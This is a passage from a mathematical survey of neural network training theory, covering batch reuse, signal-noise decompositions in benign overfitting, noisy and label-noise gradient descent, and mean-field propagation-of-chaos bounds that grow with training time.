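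Training for a fixed number of steps also limits the feedback. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) analyses an iteration that multiplies by the same random matrix A at every step. To bound the k-th entry, the proof sets row and column k of A to zero and compares the resulting iteration with the original. This gives an exponential tail bound, but its constants depend on the step number t. The bound is therefore informative for a fixed number of steps, and gives little control when the number of steps grows with the problem size unless one tracks the constants.

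LaBonte and Muthukumar use a different technique with a similar name, "leave-two-out symmetrization", to compare two gradients that are both averages over the whole data distribution. Neither gradient uses training examples, so the technique leaves out parts of a single input instead.

### What changes when training reuses its data

In practice, training passes over the same examples many times, so a theorem about fresh samples does not cover it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, for instance, such a theorem does not apply to a network that revisits the few examples contradicting the misleading feature until it has memorised them.

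Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, show that gradients on the reused sample stay close to those of the whole distribution if the set of gradients that training could produce has small Gaussian width. The Gaussian width of a set is the average, over a standard Gaussian vector g, of the largest inner product between g and any member of the set. A unit ball in 10,000 dimensions has width about 100, while any 1,000 vectors of length at most 1 have width at most 3.7. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and with the number of parameters. In effect, it is a uniform bound in which the width replaces the dimension. Banerjee and colleagues assume bounded gradients, and they infer that the width is small in practice from experiments in which gradients have few large entries or lie near a low-dimensional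 subspace.

Reusing samples can help when the gradients on the sample differ substantially from their averages. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions and the label y depends only on z, the component of the input along a hidden direction. The relevant measure of difficulty is then the information exponent, the lowest positive degree of a Hermite polynomial in z that correlates with y. It is 1 for y = z, 2 for y = z² − 1 and 3 for y = z³ − 3z. Ben Arous and colleagues found that with fresh samples and exponent 3, gradient descent needs of order d² examples, up to logarithms. A randomly initialised neuron has almost no overlap with the hidden direction, and at exponent 3 its average update toward that direction is proportional to the square of the overlap.

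*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that using the same batch only twice overcomes this limit for a broad class of targets. The cause is the term that breaks the Gaussian bound. Start a tanh neuron with output weight a near zero. The first step adds about (ηa/n) Σ_j y_j x_j to its weights, and the inner product with training input x_i then contains

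(ηa/n) y_i‖x_i‖² ≈ ηa(d/n) y_i.

With n of order d and η of order one, the neuron's input on example i now contains a copy of the example's own label y_i, which it would not on a fresh batch. In the second step, expanding the slope of tanh at this input produces a term proportional to y_i², so the gradient contains an average of y_i³x_i. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, so a single step gives no information about the hidden direction at first order. The average of y³z is 324, so the second step can move the neuron towards that direction.

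This mechanism fails for some targets. If y = z² − 1, every function of y is even in z, so its product with z averages to zero.

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) compares reusing the batch in the second step with drawing a fresh one, in networks whose width grows in proportion to the other dimensions. When the batch is reused, a leading singular vector of the weight matrix can align with a target direction of information exponent above one. In the paper's simulation, the second singular vector aligned when the batch was reused, and there was no alignment with a fresh batch.

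These results are consistent with those of Banerjee and colleagues. At n = d, the sampling noise in the average of y_i x_i has length of order one, as large as any signal, so the gradient on the sample is far from its expected value even at the first step. A bound that keeps the two close does not apply there, and a proof has to track how the weights depend on the data. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for full-batch gradient descent in the limit of many dimensions and examples. Averaging over the random dataset produces terms that link every pair of training times through the response of the errors at one time to a disturbance at the other. If each step used independent data, the average would factor into separate terms for each time, and these links between different steps would vanish.

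## Small initialisation: tracking signal and noise separately

When a network's weights start very small, training must move them many times their initial length before the network's output matters. The bounds for lazy training are then uninformative, and every trained weight vector depends on every training input. Cao and colleagues still carry out an induction by writing the trained weights as a combination of fixed vectors and tracking only the coefficients. They used this signal-noise decomposition to study benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data exactly, including the noise, and still predicts new data well.

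### One signal vector and many noise vectors

In Kou and colleagues' version, every input has two patches of d coordinates each, a crude model of an image. One patch holds ŷμ, where μ is a fixed signal vector and ŷ = ±1 is the true label. The other holds a Gaussian noise vector ξ with variance σ² per coordinate. The training label y is ŷ with its sign flipped with probability p. Only μ helps classify new examples, but when d is larger than the number of training examples n, a network can fit all the training labels from the noise patches alone.

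The network has m neurons with output sign j = +1 and m with output sign j = −1, and it applies each neuron to both patches:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_{j,r} j [ReLU(⟨w_{j,r}, ŷμ⟩) + ReLU(⟨w_{j,r}, ξ⟩)].

The loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))) over the training examples. The quantity y_i f(x_i) is the margin of example i, and g_i = 1/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i))) is the size of the loss derivative there. It starts near 1/2 and shrinks like e^(−margin) as the network fits the example. One step of gradient descent adds to a neuron with sign j the vector

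(η/(nm)) Σ_i j y_i g_i [1{⟨w, ξ_i⟩ ≥ 0} ξ_i + 1{ŷ_i⟨w, μ⟩ ≥ 0} ŷ_i μ].

Every update is a combination of μ and the n noise vectors, so for some numbers γ and ρ_i,

w(t) = w(0) + jγ(t) μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i(t) ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

The coefficients are unique if n < d, because μ and the noise vectors are then linearly independent with probability 1. Each neuron has its own set. Matching the two expressions gives their update rules, starting from zero:

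ρ_i(t+1) = ρ_i(t) + (η/(nm)) j y_i g_i 1{⟨w, ξ_i⟩ ≥ 0} ‖ξ_i‖²,

γ(t+1) = γ(t) + (η/(nm)) ‖μ‖² Σ_i y_i ŷ_i g_i 1{ŷ_i⟨w, μ⟩ ≥ 0}.

The product y_i ŷ_i is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a flipped one, so correctly labelled examples raise γ and flipped ones lower it. ρ_i never decreases if the example's label matches the neuron's sign, and never increases otherwise.

### Randomness in fixed inner products

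The inner product of a trained neuron with a training noise vector is now

⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩ = ⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ + ρ_i + jγ⟨μ, ξ_i⟩/‖μ‖² + Σ_{k≠i} ρ_k⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖².

The weights at step t depend on the data in a complicated way, but every inner product on the right involves only the starting weights, the signal and the noise vectors. Standard Gaussian bounds therefore apply to all of them at time zero. Training changes only the scalars γ and ρ_i, which evolve deterministically once the random initialisation and data are fixed.

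If no coefficient exceeds α in absolute value, then Kou and colleagues show that ρ_i differs from the true change in ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ by at most 5nα√(log(6n²/δ)/d). Their proof needs this error to be at most 1/12, with α = 4 log T* for a training horizon T*. Solving for the dimension gives

d ≥ 57,600 n² log(6n²/δ) (log T*)².

For the simulations with 20 examples, this explicit version requires about 6 billion dimensions, compared with 84,000 if the theorem's constant C is set to 1.

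### The induction on scalars

The horizon T* can be any polynomial in d, n, m and the inverse target loss, divided by the step size. Kou and colleagues show that, up to T*, the following hold together:

- a coefficient ρ_i on an example of the neuron's own sign lies between 0 and 4 log T*;
- a coefficient on an example of the opposite sign stays between a small negative number and 0;
- g_i/g_k is at most a constant for every pair of examples;
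- a neuron that starts out active on the noise of an example of its own sign stays active on it;
- γ never decreases, and its ratio to the sum of the neuron's positive ρ_i stays of order ‖μ‖²/(σ²d).

Once a negative coefficient ρ_i has fallen below −⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ by more than the interference, the neuron's inner product with ξ_i is negative. The neuron is then off for that patch, so ρ_i stops changing.

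Positive coefficients grow only logarithmically. All neurons that are active on ξ_i receive the same update, because the slope of ReLU is 1 wherever it is not 0. At least 0.4m neurons of the right sign are active from the start, so if one of them has reached ρ_i = ρ, they all have, and the margin is at least 0.4ρ up to a small error. The next update is then at most proportional to e^(−0.4ρ), which limits ρ to about 2.5 log t, below the bound of 4 log T*.

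*Balanced derivatives.* Chatterji and Long introduced this part of the argument in 2021 for linear classifiers. Its extensions to networks relied on smooth activations, so Kou and colleagues had to rebuild it for ReLU. The margin of example i is close to (1/m) Σ_r ρ_i, summed over the neurons with sign y_i. (The published lemma omits the factor 1/m, which follows from the definition of the network.) Suppose example i has a larger margin than example k. The number of active neurons lies between 0.4m and m, and the squared noise length between σ²d/2 and 3σ²d/2, so these factors can make i's margin grow at most 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times as fast as k's. But g_i shrinks relative to g_k as the gap widens. When k's margin is positive and the gap exceeds 2.7, g_k is more than 7.5 times g_i, so the gap narrows. The gap therefore cannot grow much beyond 2.7, and the derivatives stay within a factor of about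 15 of each other. In a simulation with d = 100, far below what the theorem requires, the largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6.

*Active neurons.* If a neuron is active on ξ_i and has sign y_i, one step raises ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ by at least (η/(nm)) g_i σ²d/2 through its own term. The other examples can lower it by at most

(η/(nm)) · n · max_k g_k · 2σ²√(d log(6n²/δ)).

Balance lets the proof replace max_k g_k by a constant times g_i. Example i's own term then exceeds the noise terms from the other examples whenever d is a large multiple of n² log(n²/δ), and a similar comparison handles the signal. The inner product therefore increases and the neuron stays active. Without balance, an example that the network had already fitted would have a very small term of its own, and the terms from badly fitted examples could make its neurons inactive.

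When the derivatives are balanced, the sums in the updates of γ and Σ ρ_i are both constant fractions of ng, where g is the common size of the derivatives. The ratio of the two increments is therefore of order ‖μ‖²/(σ²d) at every step, so the ratio of the totals is too. This still holds with flipped labels if the correctly labelled examples together contribute more than the flipped ones. If a flipped example can have 15 times the derivative of a correct one, the flip rate p must be below about 6 per cent. The theorem requires p ≤ 1/C.

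These statements depend on one another, so the induction hypothesis has to include them all. The balance argument uses the number of active neurons, neurons stay active because the derivatives are balanced, and both arguments need the coefficient bounds to keep the interference small.

### When the fitted network predicts well

The training loss reaches any target ε within about mn/(ηεσ²d) steps, up to logarithms. Whether the network then predicts well depends on how its response to the signal compares with its response to new noise. Suppose the coefficients on a neuron's own examples are about ρ. Ignoring constants, γ is about ρ · n‖μ‖²/(σ²d). The absorbed noise has length about ρ√n/(σ√d), so its inner product with an independent noise vector is about ρ√(n/d). The square of the ratio of these two responses is

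n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

The theorem of Kou and colleagues bounds the test error in terms of this quantity. If it is at least a constant C_1, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C_2σ⁴d)), close to the lowest possible error p. If it is at most a smaller constant C_3, the test error is at least p + 0.1. Both bounds hold from the time the loss converges until T*.

If n = 100, σ = 1 and d = 1,000,000, noise vectors have length about 1,000 and the threshold is at ‖μ‖ = 10. For a signal of length 20, the response to a training example's own noise is ρ, the response to the signal is 0.04ρ, and the typical response to new noise is 0.01ρ. The network fits its training set almost entirely by memorising noise, but the memorised noise has very little effect on new inputs.

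The lower bound on the error needs anti-concentration. Let G(ξ) be the summed response of the trained neurons to a new noise patch ξ, and let B be a bound on their summed response to the signal. Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ, such that the increases in G from ξ to ξ + v and from −ξ to −ξ + v sum to at least 4B, so |G| is at least B at one or more of these four points. Shifting the Gaussian noise by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03, and ξ and −ξ have the same distribution, so |G(ξ)| ≥ B with probability at least 0.22. In half of these cases the noise opposes the true label and the network misclassifies the example.

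### Steeper activations and the two-stage argument

Cao and colleagues use the activation max(z, 0)^q with q > 2, on data without label flips and with noise exactly orthogonal to μ. Its slope is proportional to z^(q−1), so a neuron's overlap z with a vector grows at a rate proportional to z^(q−1), slowly at first and then explosively. While all the g_i are still of constant order, the overlap with μ takes off after a time of about

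m/(η σ0^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q),

and the overlap with a noise vector after about nm/(η σ0^(q−2) (σ√d)^q). The extra n appears because each noise vector occurs in one example, while the signal occurs in all of them. With SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) for the signal-to-noise ratio, the second time is n·SNR^q times the first.

The signal overlap takes off while the noise overlap is still close to its initial size. With q = 3, an overlap that takes off at time T has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − t/T) at an earlier time t. If the noise overlap needs eight times as long as the signal overlap to take off, it has grown by only 14 per cent when the signal takes off.

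The loss derivatives then begin to shrink, and the second stage must show that the component that grew more slowly, signal or noise, does not catch up. When the signal grew faster, the proof compares the weights with a fixed reference point, the starting weights plus a large multiple of the signal. The squared distance to this point bounds the total loss over the remaining steps. Since g_i never exceeds the loss on example i, this distance also bounds the total of later updates to the noise coefficients, which stay near their starting size. The test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²) when n·SNR^q is large, and of constant order when n·SNR^q is small.

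This argument follows only the leading neuron. It fails for ReLU because all the active neurons move at the same speed and none pulls ahead, so Kou and colleagues track a ratio for every neuron instead. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the intermediate case, q = 2, where overlaps grow exponentially. The table compares the signal thresholds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Below its threshold, gradient descent fits the training data but predicts poorly on new data.

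| Activation | Growth of a small overlap | Threshold for SNR | Value at n = 1,000, d = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | constant speed | (nd)^(−1/4) | 0.003 |
| ReLU squared | exponential | n^(−1/2) | 0.03 |
| ReLU cubed | explosive | n^(−1/3) | 0.1 |

Plain ReLU networks tolerate the weakest signals, because they learn more slowly and so keep learning the signal while they memorise the noise. However, the theorem of Kou and colleagues also limits how strong the signal can be. It assumes d ≥ C n‖μ‖² log(T*)/σ², which makes n·SNR² small. The theorem therefore covers signal-to-noise ratios between about (nd)^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2), where noise dominates the training margins throughout.

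### Why the starting scale has two limits

For the steeper activations, σ0 can be too small as well as too large. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, give an explicit window. Their activation is a power z^q, with q ≥ 3, up to a threshold κ and a straight line of slope 1 beyond it. For a signal too weak to win the race, they show that gradient descent memorises the noise if

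C n √log(n²/δ) log(T*) / (σd) ≤ σ0 ≤ κ^((q−1)/(q−2)) / (C max{‖μ‖ m^(2/(q−2)) n^(1/(q−2)) √log(mn/δ), σ√d}).

Multiplying the lower limit on σ0 by σ√d gives a condition on σ0σ√d, the typical overlap of a starting weight vector with a noise vector. Up to logarithms, this overlap must exceed n/√d, the size of the interference from the other examples. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) states the same requirement with constants: σ0σ√d/4 must be at least 20nα√(log(4n²/δ)/d), where α bounds the coefficients. A neuron with a steep activation learns example i only by amplifying its initial overlap with that example's noise. If interference cancels this overlap, the activation's slope there is nearly zero and growth stalls.

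The upper limit on σ0 has two parts. The first, 1/(Cσ√d), keeps the starting outputs small, so all loss derivatives begin near 1/2 and a first stage exists. The second, which contains ‖μ‖, keeps the signal overlap near its starting value until T*, long after the network has fitted the noise.

With q = 3, κ = 1, n = 100, m = 10, δ = 0.01, T* = 10⁶, SNR = 0.1 and every C equal to 1, the theorem requires d of about 5×10¹⁸ and a starting overlap σ0σ√d between roughly 2×10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁴. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, no starting scale qualifies, because the lower limit on the overlap is 96 even without the factor log T*, and the upper limit is at most 1 if κ ≤ 1.

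For ReLU, Kou and colleagues need only an upper limit on the scale σ0 of the starting weights, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which neurons are active, and an active neuron gets the full gradient however small its overlap is. Their limit is σ0σ√d ≤ √(n/d)/C, with a separate condition for the signal. The right-hand side is the size of the response of memorised noise to a new noise vector, so the limit prevents the starting weights from adding a larger random response.

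A smaller σ0 also lengthens the first stage of training, which lasts in proportion to σ0^(−(q−2)) in the analysis of Cao and colleagues. Accuracy can be misleading during that stage. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained networks from very small weights and saw accuracy rise while the loss barely changed, then fall sharply, and recover only much later. They observed this in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and proved it for linear networks with several layers. The theorems in this section are consistent with such behaviour, because they bound the test error only after the network has begun to fit its data.

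### Fresh randomness during training

The induction above needs probabilistic arguments only at time zero. When the training algorithm is random, the proof also needs them during training, and the extra work depends on how the randomness enters the algorithm.

Shi and colleagues study differentially private gradient descent, which protects the training data by adding an independent Gaussian vector b_k to each neuron's gradient at every step k. This adds the term −η Σ_k b_k to the decomposition. The sum doesn't depend on the data or the weights, so its inner products with μ and the ξ_i are Gaussian at each step. A union bound over neurons, examples and steps controls them all, but introduces a logarithm of the training time into the bound.

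The added noise can help by carrying the signal overlap of at least one neuron past κ, where the slope is 1. The signal then grows at full speed. With early stopping, the test error is at most 0.01 for moderately weak signals, including some for which ordinary gradient descent fails. In simulations at the highest noise level, private training reached 95 per cent accuracy and ordinary training 75 per cent.

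Label-noise gradient descent is harder to analyse. At every step, Huang and colleagues flip each training label independently with probability p before computing the gradient. A flip reverses the sign of the update to ρ_i, and the size of the update depends on the current weights, so the accumulated noise is not a sum of independent terms. The proof replaces the deterministic induction with separate arguments for γ and ρ_i.

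For γ, the update averages over all n examples, so the flips largely cancel within one step. This requires p to be at least of order log d/√(mn), so that the number of flips stays close to its mean. For ρ_i there is only one example to average over. Let ι_i be the average over neurons of the squared coefficients on example i, which for the squared ReLU is approximately the margin. With probability 1 − p, ι_i grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^(ι_i)), and with probability p it shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−ι_i)). (The published approximation has ι_i² in the exponents, which doesn't match the definition of the margin.) The two effects balance at

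ι_i = log((1 − p)/p),

which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. Above this level the expected change is negative, so the process is a supermartingale, a random sequence that does not increase on average. Huang and colleagues use Azuma's inequality and a union bound over the second stage to show that ι_i stays within a constant of a fixed value.

Meanwhile the signal coefficient keeps growing exponentially, because the network never fits the data well enough for the derivatives to vanish. The training loss stays of constant order, but the test error is at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²). Ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 0.24 on the same data.

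The theorem assumes that the starting scale σ0 is at least of order n/(σd^(3/4)) and at most of order 1/(σ√d), up to logarithms. Both bounds can hold only if d is at least of order n⁴, although the paper lists a requirement of order n² for d. A second upper bound on σ0, 1/(‖μ‖d^(5/8)), restricts the theorem to signals with ‖μ‖ at most about σd^(1/8)/n.

### Labels from a weaker network

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, change the labels instead of the algorithm. They train a linear network, the weak model, on correct labels, then train a two-layer ReLU network, the strong model, on the weak model's labels. Each input has two signal patches and one noise patch. Easy signals always point the same way for a given label. Hard signals occur with both signs, so a linear model cannot use them and guesses at random on examples with only hard signals. Almost all the wrong labels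 are therefore on these examples, half of which are mislabelled.

The strong model can learn a hard signal ν from mixed examples, which contain one easy and one hard signal and which the weak model labels correctly. The update to the coefficient of ν is again a difference between the contributions of correctly and wrongly labelled examples, weighted by the derivatives g_i. When n is below σ²d/‖μ‖², up to constants and logarithms, noise memorisation dominates every margin. The derivatives then stay balanced as before, and the correctly labelled examples outweigh the wrongly labelled ones if there are enough mixed examples. If p_b is the fraction of mixed examples, the strong model learns the hard signal when n p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) exceeds a constant and fails to learn it when this quantity is below a smaller constant.

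In their simulation, this quantity is 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. The strong model ended near the weak model's 85 per cent accuracy with 75 examples and above it with 2,000.

With abundant data the balance argument fails. The network learns the signals before it memorises much noise, so correctly labelled examples soon have small derivatives, while the derivatives of wrongly labelled examples stay large because their labels conflict with the learned signals. Oh and colleagues prove that at a suitable early stopping time the strong model predicts the true label of every training example, including those whose given label is wrong. They have no theorem for longer training. With 20,000 examples, test accuracy approached 100 per cent and then fell as training accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to the large derivatives of the mislabelled examples, which they say eventually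 outweigh those of the correctly labelled ones and cause the network to lose the hard signals.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Exact orthogonality between signal and noise makes γ easy to track, but Kou and colleagues show that the analysis needs little more to handle Gaussian noise in all directions. The overlap |⟨ξ_i, μ⟩| is at most ‖μ‖σ√(2 log(6n/δ)), which is small compared with ‖μ‖² when ‖μ‖² ≥ Cσ² log(n/δ), a condition they add. The later papers on private training, label noise and weak labels assume orthogonal noise again for simplicity. None of these results covers noise strongly correlated with the signal, such as a background that usually accompanies one class.

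*Dimension far above sample size.* The decomposition holds exactly whenever n < d, but the induction needs d of order n² because it must control every example separately. With more examples than dimensions, the noise vectors are linearly dependent, so the coefficients are no longer unique and ρ_i need not measure how well the network has memorised example i. Karhadkar and colleagues reach d of order n for a leaky ReLU only by giving up this example-by-example tracking. Park and colleagues observe that nearly all proofs of benign overfitting concern high dimension, and point to several negative results for fixed dimension. Their own theorem, for regression with lazy training, needs the dimension to grow only logarithmically with the sample size, so the n² condition comes from this method of proof and is not a general requirement for benign overfitting.

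When the data has a single signal direction μ, a linear classifier is already optimal, so a neural network has no advantage. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2024) study labels that depend on the exclusive-or of two features, which no linear classifier can represent. They show that two-layer convolutional networks still learn efficiently, even when the features are highly correlated. Linear classifiers also fail on the hard signals of Oh and colleagues. The proof for those signals needs one coefficient for each signal vector and sign, and different neurons learn ν and −ν, depending on the sign of their starting overlap.

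All the networks above train only the hidden weights. Huang and colleagues expect the squared ReLU to behave like a ReLU network in which both layers train, though they do not prove it. They expect this because a ReLU neuron's contribution, its output weight a times ReLU(⟨w, x⟩), is quadratic in its parameters. Under gradient flow, a² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate, so they stay equal if they start equal. The contribution then has size ‖w‖ · ReLU(⟨w, x⟩), which is close to ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)² only when w points along x and x has length about 1. A neuron that has absorbed noise from many examples is far from that case. The speed at which it learns one example would depend, through ‖w‖, on everything else it has learned, so an induction on the coefficients would have to track ‖w‖ as well.

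## Errors that grow with training time

The convergence proof of Du and colleagues covers unlimited training because λ0 makes the error shrink at every step. Other proofs compare two training runs, such as those of a finite network and its infinitely wide limit, and often nothing makes the gap between the runs shrink. A small gap can then grow at every step, so the required network width depends on how long training lasts.

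### Growth, drift and contraction

Let e(t) be the gap after t steps, with e(0) = 0. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most ε and stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. Here L bounds how strongly the gradient changes with the weights. Then

e(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηL) e(t) + ε.

An error that enters at one step grows during all the later ones, so the total after T steps is a geometric series:

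e(T) ≤ ε Σ_{s<T} (1 + ηL)^s = ε((1 + ηL)^T − 1)/(ηL) ≤ ε(e^(ηLT) − 1)/(ηL).

This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. If each step instead multiplies the existing gap by 1 − ηλ, the series sums to less than ε/(ηλ), however long training lasts.

The table compares the bounds for T = 2000 steps, ηL = ηλ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01/√m. The last column gives the width that keeps the gap below 0.1.

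| Effect of one step on the existing gap | Bound after 2,000 steps | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.01 | 4.9×10⁸/√m | 2.4×10¹⁹ |
| Leaves it unchanged | 20/√m | 40,000 |
| Multiplies it by 0.99 | 1/√m | 100 |

In the growing case, extra width keeps the gap small for only a little longer. A million neurons keep it below 0.1 for 461 steps, and four million do so for 530. Random errors with mean zero partly cancel, as in the martingale bounds above, but this lowers the growing bound only by a factor of about 14, because the earliest errors have the most time to grow and so dominate the sum.

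Two runs can separate exponentially, for instance when they start on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss. The Grönwall bound is pessimistic because it uses the worst growth rate at every step. If the rate at step s is L_s, the gap between the runs grows by a factor of at most exp(η Σ L_s), so a proof only has to bound the sum of the rates.

### Finite networks and the mean-field limit

The mean-field limit describes a network whose neurons move far during training. The network's output is the average (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x), with 1/m in place of the earlier 1/√m. The step size grows with m so that each neuron moves a distance of order one. A neuron's velocity depends on its own position and on the network's current output. As m goes to infinity, the output depends only on the distribution of the neurons, which evolves deterministically.

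To compare a finite network with this limit, theorists pair each neuron with an imaginary partner.

1. The partner starts at the same random position as the real neuron, but moves with the velocity that the infinite network would give it.
2. The partners do not affect one another, so they remain independent draws from the limiting distribution at every time. Ordinary concentration bounds therefore apply to them throughout training, and the average output of the m partners stays within order 1/√m of the infinite network's output.
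3. The gap between a neuron and its partner grows for three reasons: they are at different positions, the other real neurons have drifted from their partners, and m partners only approximate the infinite network.

If L bounds each of the first two effects, the largest gap grows at a rate of at most 2L times its current size, plus a term of order 1/√m. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the gap by a term of order e^(2Lt)/√m. Probabilists call this kind of result propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that the particles are nearly independent.

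The pairing deals with the dependence of trained weights on one another, but its error bound grows exponentially with training time, so it is useful only for short times. Suppose the squared difference between the two outputs is at most e^T/m, where T is the training time and m is the number of neurons, and the input dimension d is 1,000. Keeping this bound below 0.01 takes 100,000 neurons up to time log d ≈ 7, 5×10¹⁵ up to time √d ≈ 32, and more than 10⁴³⁰ up to time d. A width polynomial in d therefore keeps the bound small only up to a time of order log d.

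For deeper networks the dependence on time can be worse. Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, bound the largest gap between any weight and its counterpart by

e^(K(1 + T^K)) (1/√m + √η),

up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the smaller of the two hidden widths and K is a constant. Even with K = 1, keeping the gap below 0.1 up to T = 10 takes more than 10¹¹ neurons per layer. The step size must shrink to match, which means over 10¹² training steps. With K = 2, the width rises to about 10¹⁷⁷.

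### Polynomial time for some target functions

Many learning problems require training for longer than order log d. For a target with information exponent k* > 2, a neuron starts with an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction and needs time of order d^((k*−2)/2) to find it. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) prove in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that polynomial width suffices for some of these targets.

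The target is y = σ(w*·x) plus noise, with Gaussian inputs. The network also uses σ as its activation and keeps every weight vector at length 1. The function σ is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and lowest Hermite degree k* ≥ 4. If the network has m ≥ d^(13k*) neurons and is trained on n ≥ d^(11k*) examples, it stays close to the infinite network until that network has learned the target to any fixed accuracy. The paper's introduction gives the learning time as d^(k*/2), but the theorem gives d^((k*−2)/2). For k* = 4, the theorem's time is of order d and the required width is d⁵², which is 10¹⁰⁴ for d = 100.

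The proof replaces the worst growth rate by the actual one. Let α be a neuron's overlap with w*. For a target that is a single Hermite polynomial of degree k, α grows at a rate of about α^(k−1) while it is small. A small displacement of the neuron grows at a rate of at most about (k − 1)α^(k−2) times itself, which is k − 1 times the relative growth rate of α. Over any period, the displacement therefore grows by a factor of at most

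(α at the end / α at the start)^(k−1).

With k = 4 and d = 10,000, the overlap starts near 0.01 and takes a time of about 5,000 to reach 1. The displacement grows by a factor of at most a million over that period, whereas assuming the largest growth rate, 3, throughout would give a factor of e^15,000. The difference arises because the neuron spends nearly all its time where it moves slowly and its displacement grows slowly.

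Interactions between neurons complicate this argument. A neuron whose displacement has just grown by a polynomial factor can push a second neuron off course, which then amplifies the error in turn. A chain of such transfers could produce exponential growth even if no single neuron does. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out with assumptions on the infinite network, which they verify for the targets above:

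- A displacement of one neuron grows by at most a polynomial factor up to the final time T.
- Neurons still far from the target direction feel little from a disturbance elsewhere, on average at most of order 1/T.
- Near the target direction the loss curves upwards for each neuron, so displacements shrink there, at a rate proportional to the square root of the loss.
- If the target has several hidden directions, rotations that leave the problem unchanged can carry any one of them to any other.

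They also assume smooth activations and data without heavy tails.

The average displacement is a poor quantity to track close to the target, because interactions between neurons can increase it. If a tenth of the neurons are displaced by one unit and the others not at all, the interaction pushes every neuron back by 0.1 per unit of time. The displaced tenth moves closer to the target and the other nine tenths move away, so the average displacement rises from 0.1 at a rate of 0.08. Glasgow and colleagues add a second term that falls whenever the displacements are unbalanced like this, so that interactions do not increase the sum of the two terms.

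Their estimate needs the upward curvature near the target. Without it, the bound on the gap contains a factor exp(√(CT)), which is about 10⁴³ for C = 1 and T = 10,000. The curvature condition can hold only if the target consists of finitely many neurons of the same type as the network's. This excludes targets built from a function other than the activation and targets whose directions fill a circle. In simulations of both kinds, finite networks still followed wider ones closely. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target of this general type where finite and wider networks would disagree, but found none.

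The agreement between a finite network and its infinite-width limit fails when the weights can grow without limit. With an activation such as ReLU raised to a power, an infinite network contains some neurons whose starting overlap is far above average, and it can learn by enlarging them. For k = 4 this takes a time of order √d instead of d. At d = 10,000 it relies on neurons with a starting overlap near 0.1, which is ten standard deviations above average and has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A network of realistic width has no such neurons, so it learns much more slowly than its limit, and a better proof could not close this gap.

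### Contraction from noise or from a penalty

Adding independent Gaussian noise to every gradient step is one way to obtain a bound that holds for all times. The infinite-width version, called mean-field Langevin dynamics, minimises the loss plus a penalty that favours spread-out distributions of neurons. The noise eventually carries a neuron out of any region, so its starting point stops mattering and the effect of old errors fades.

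A log-Sobolev inequality measures how fast. A distribution π satisfies it with constant α if, for every other distribution ρ,

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ (1/(2α)) E_ρ‖∇ log(ρ/π)‖²,

where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far ρ is from π. Noisy gradient flow with noise strength τ towards a fixed π reduces the relative entropy at a rate of τ times the expectation on the right. By the inequality, this is at least 2ατ times the relative entropy itself, which therefore decays like e^(−2ατt). In a neural network π changes as the neurons move, because each neuron's surroundings depend on all the others. The proof therefore needs one constant α that works for every π that can arise, which is what "uniform" means here. The finite network keeps adding errors, but they now decay at a fixed rate, as in the last row of the table. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025)

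 reviews bounds of this kind, in which the error is of order 1/(αm) at all times.

The constant α can be extremely small. If the loss varies by at most B as a single neuron moves around, the standard estimate lowers α by a factor of up to e^(B/τ). For B = 1 and τ = 0.05 this is e²⁰ ≈ 4.9×10⁸, the same factor as in the growing row of the table. The factor increases both the required width, which depends on 1/α, and the training time, because the decay rate is proportional to α. Stronger noise would avoid this but would also keep the network from reaching a low loss. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* quotes a bound that holds for networks of every finite width, but it has 1/τ² in the exponent instead of 1/τ. As Glasgow and colleagues remark, the exponential now appears in the running time instead of the comparison.

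A strong enough ridge penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero, can also give contraction without added noise. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, study stochastic gradient descent that uses a new example at every step. With penalty strength λ and step size γ, one update multiplies the distance between two sets of weights by at most

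|1 − γλ| + γλ_*, where λ_* = (A + B)Q + M².

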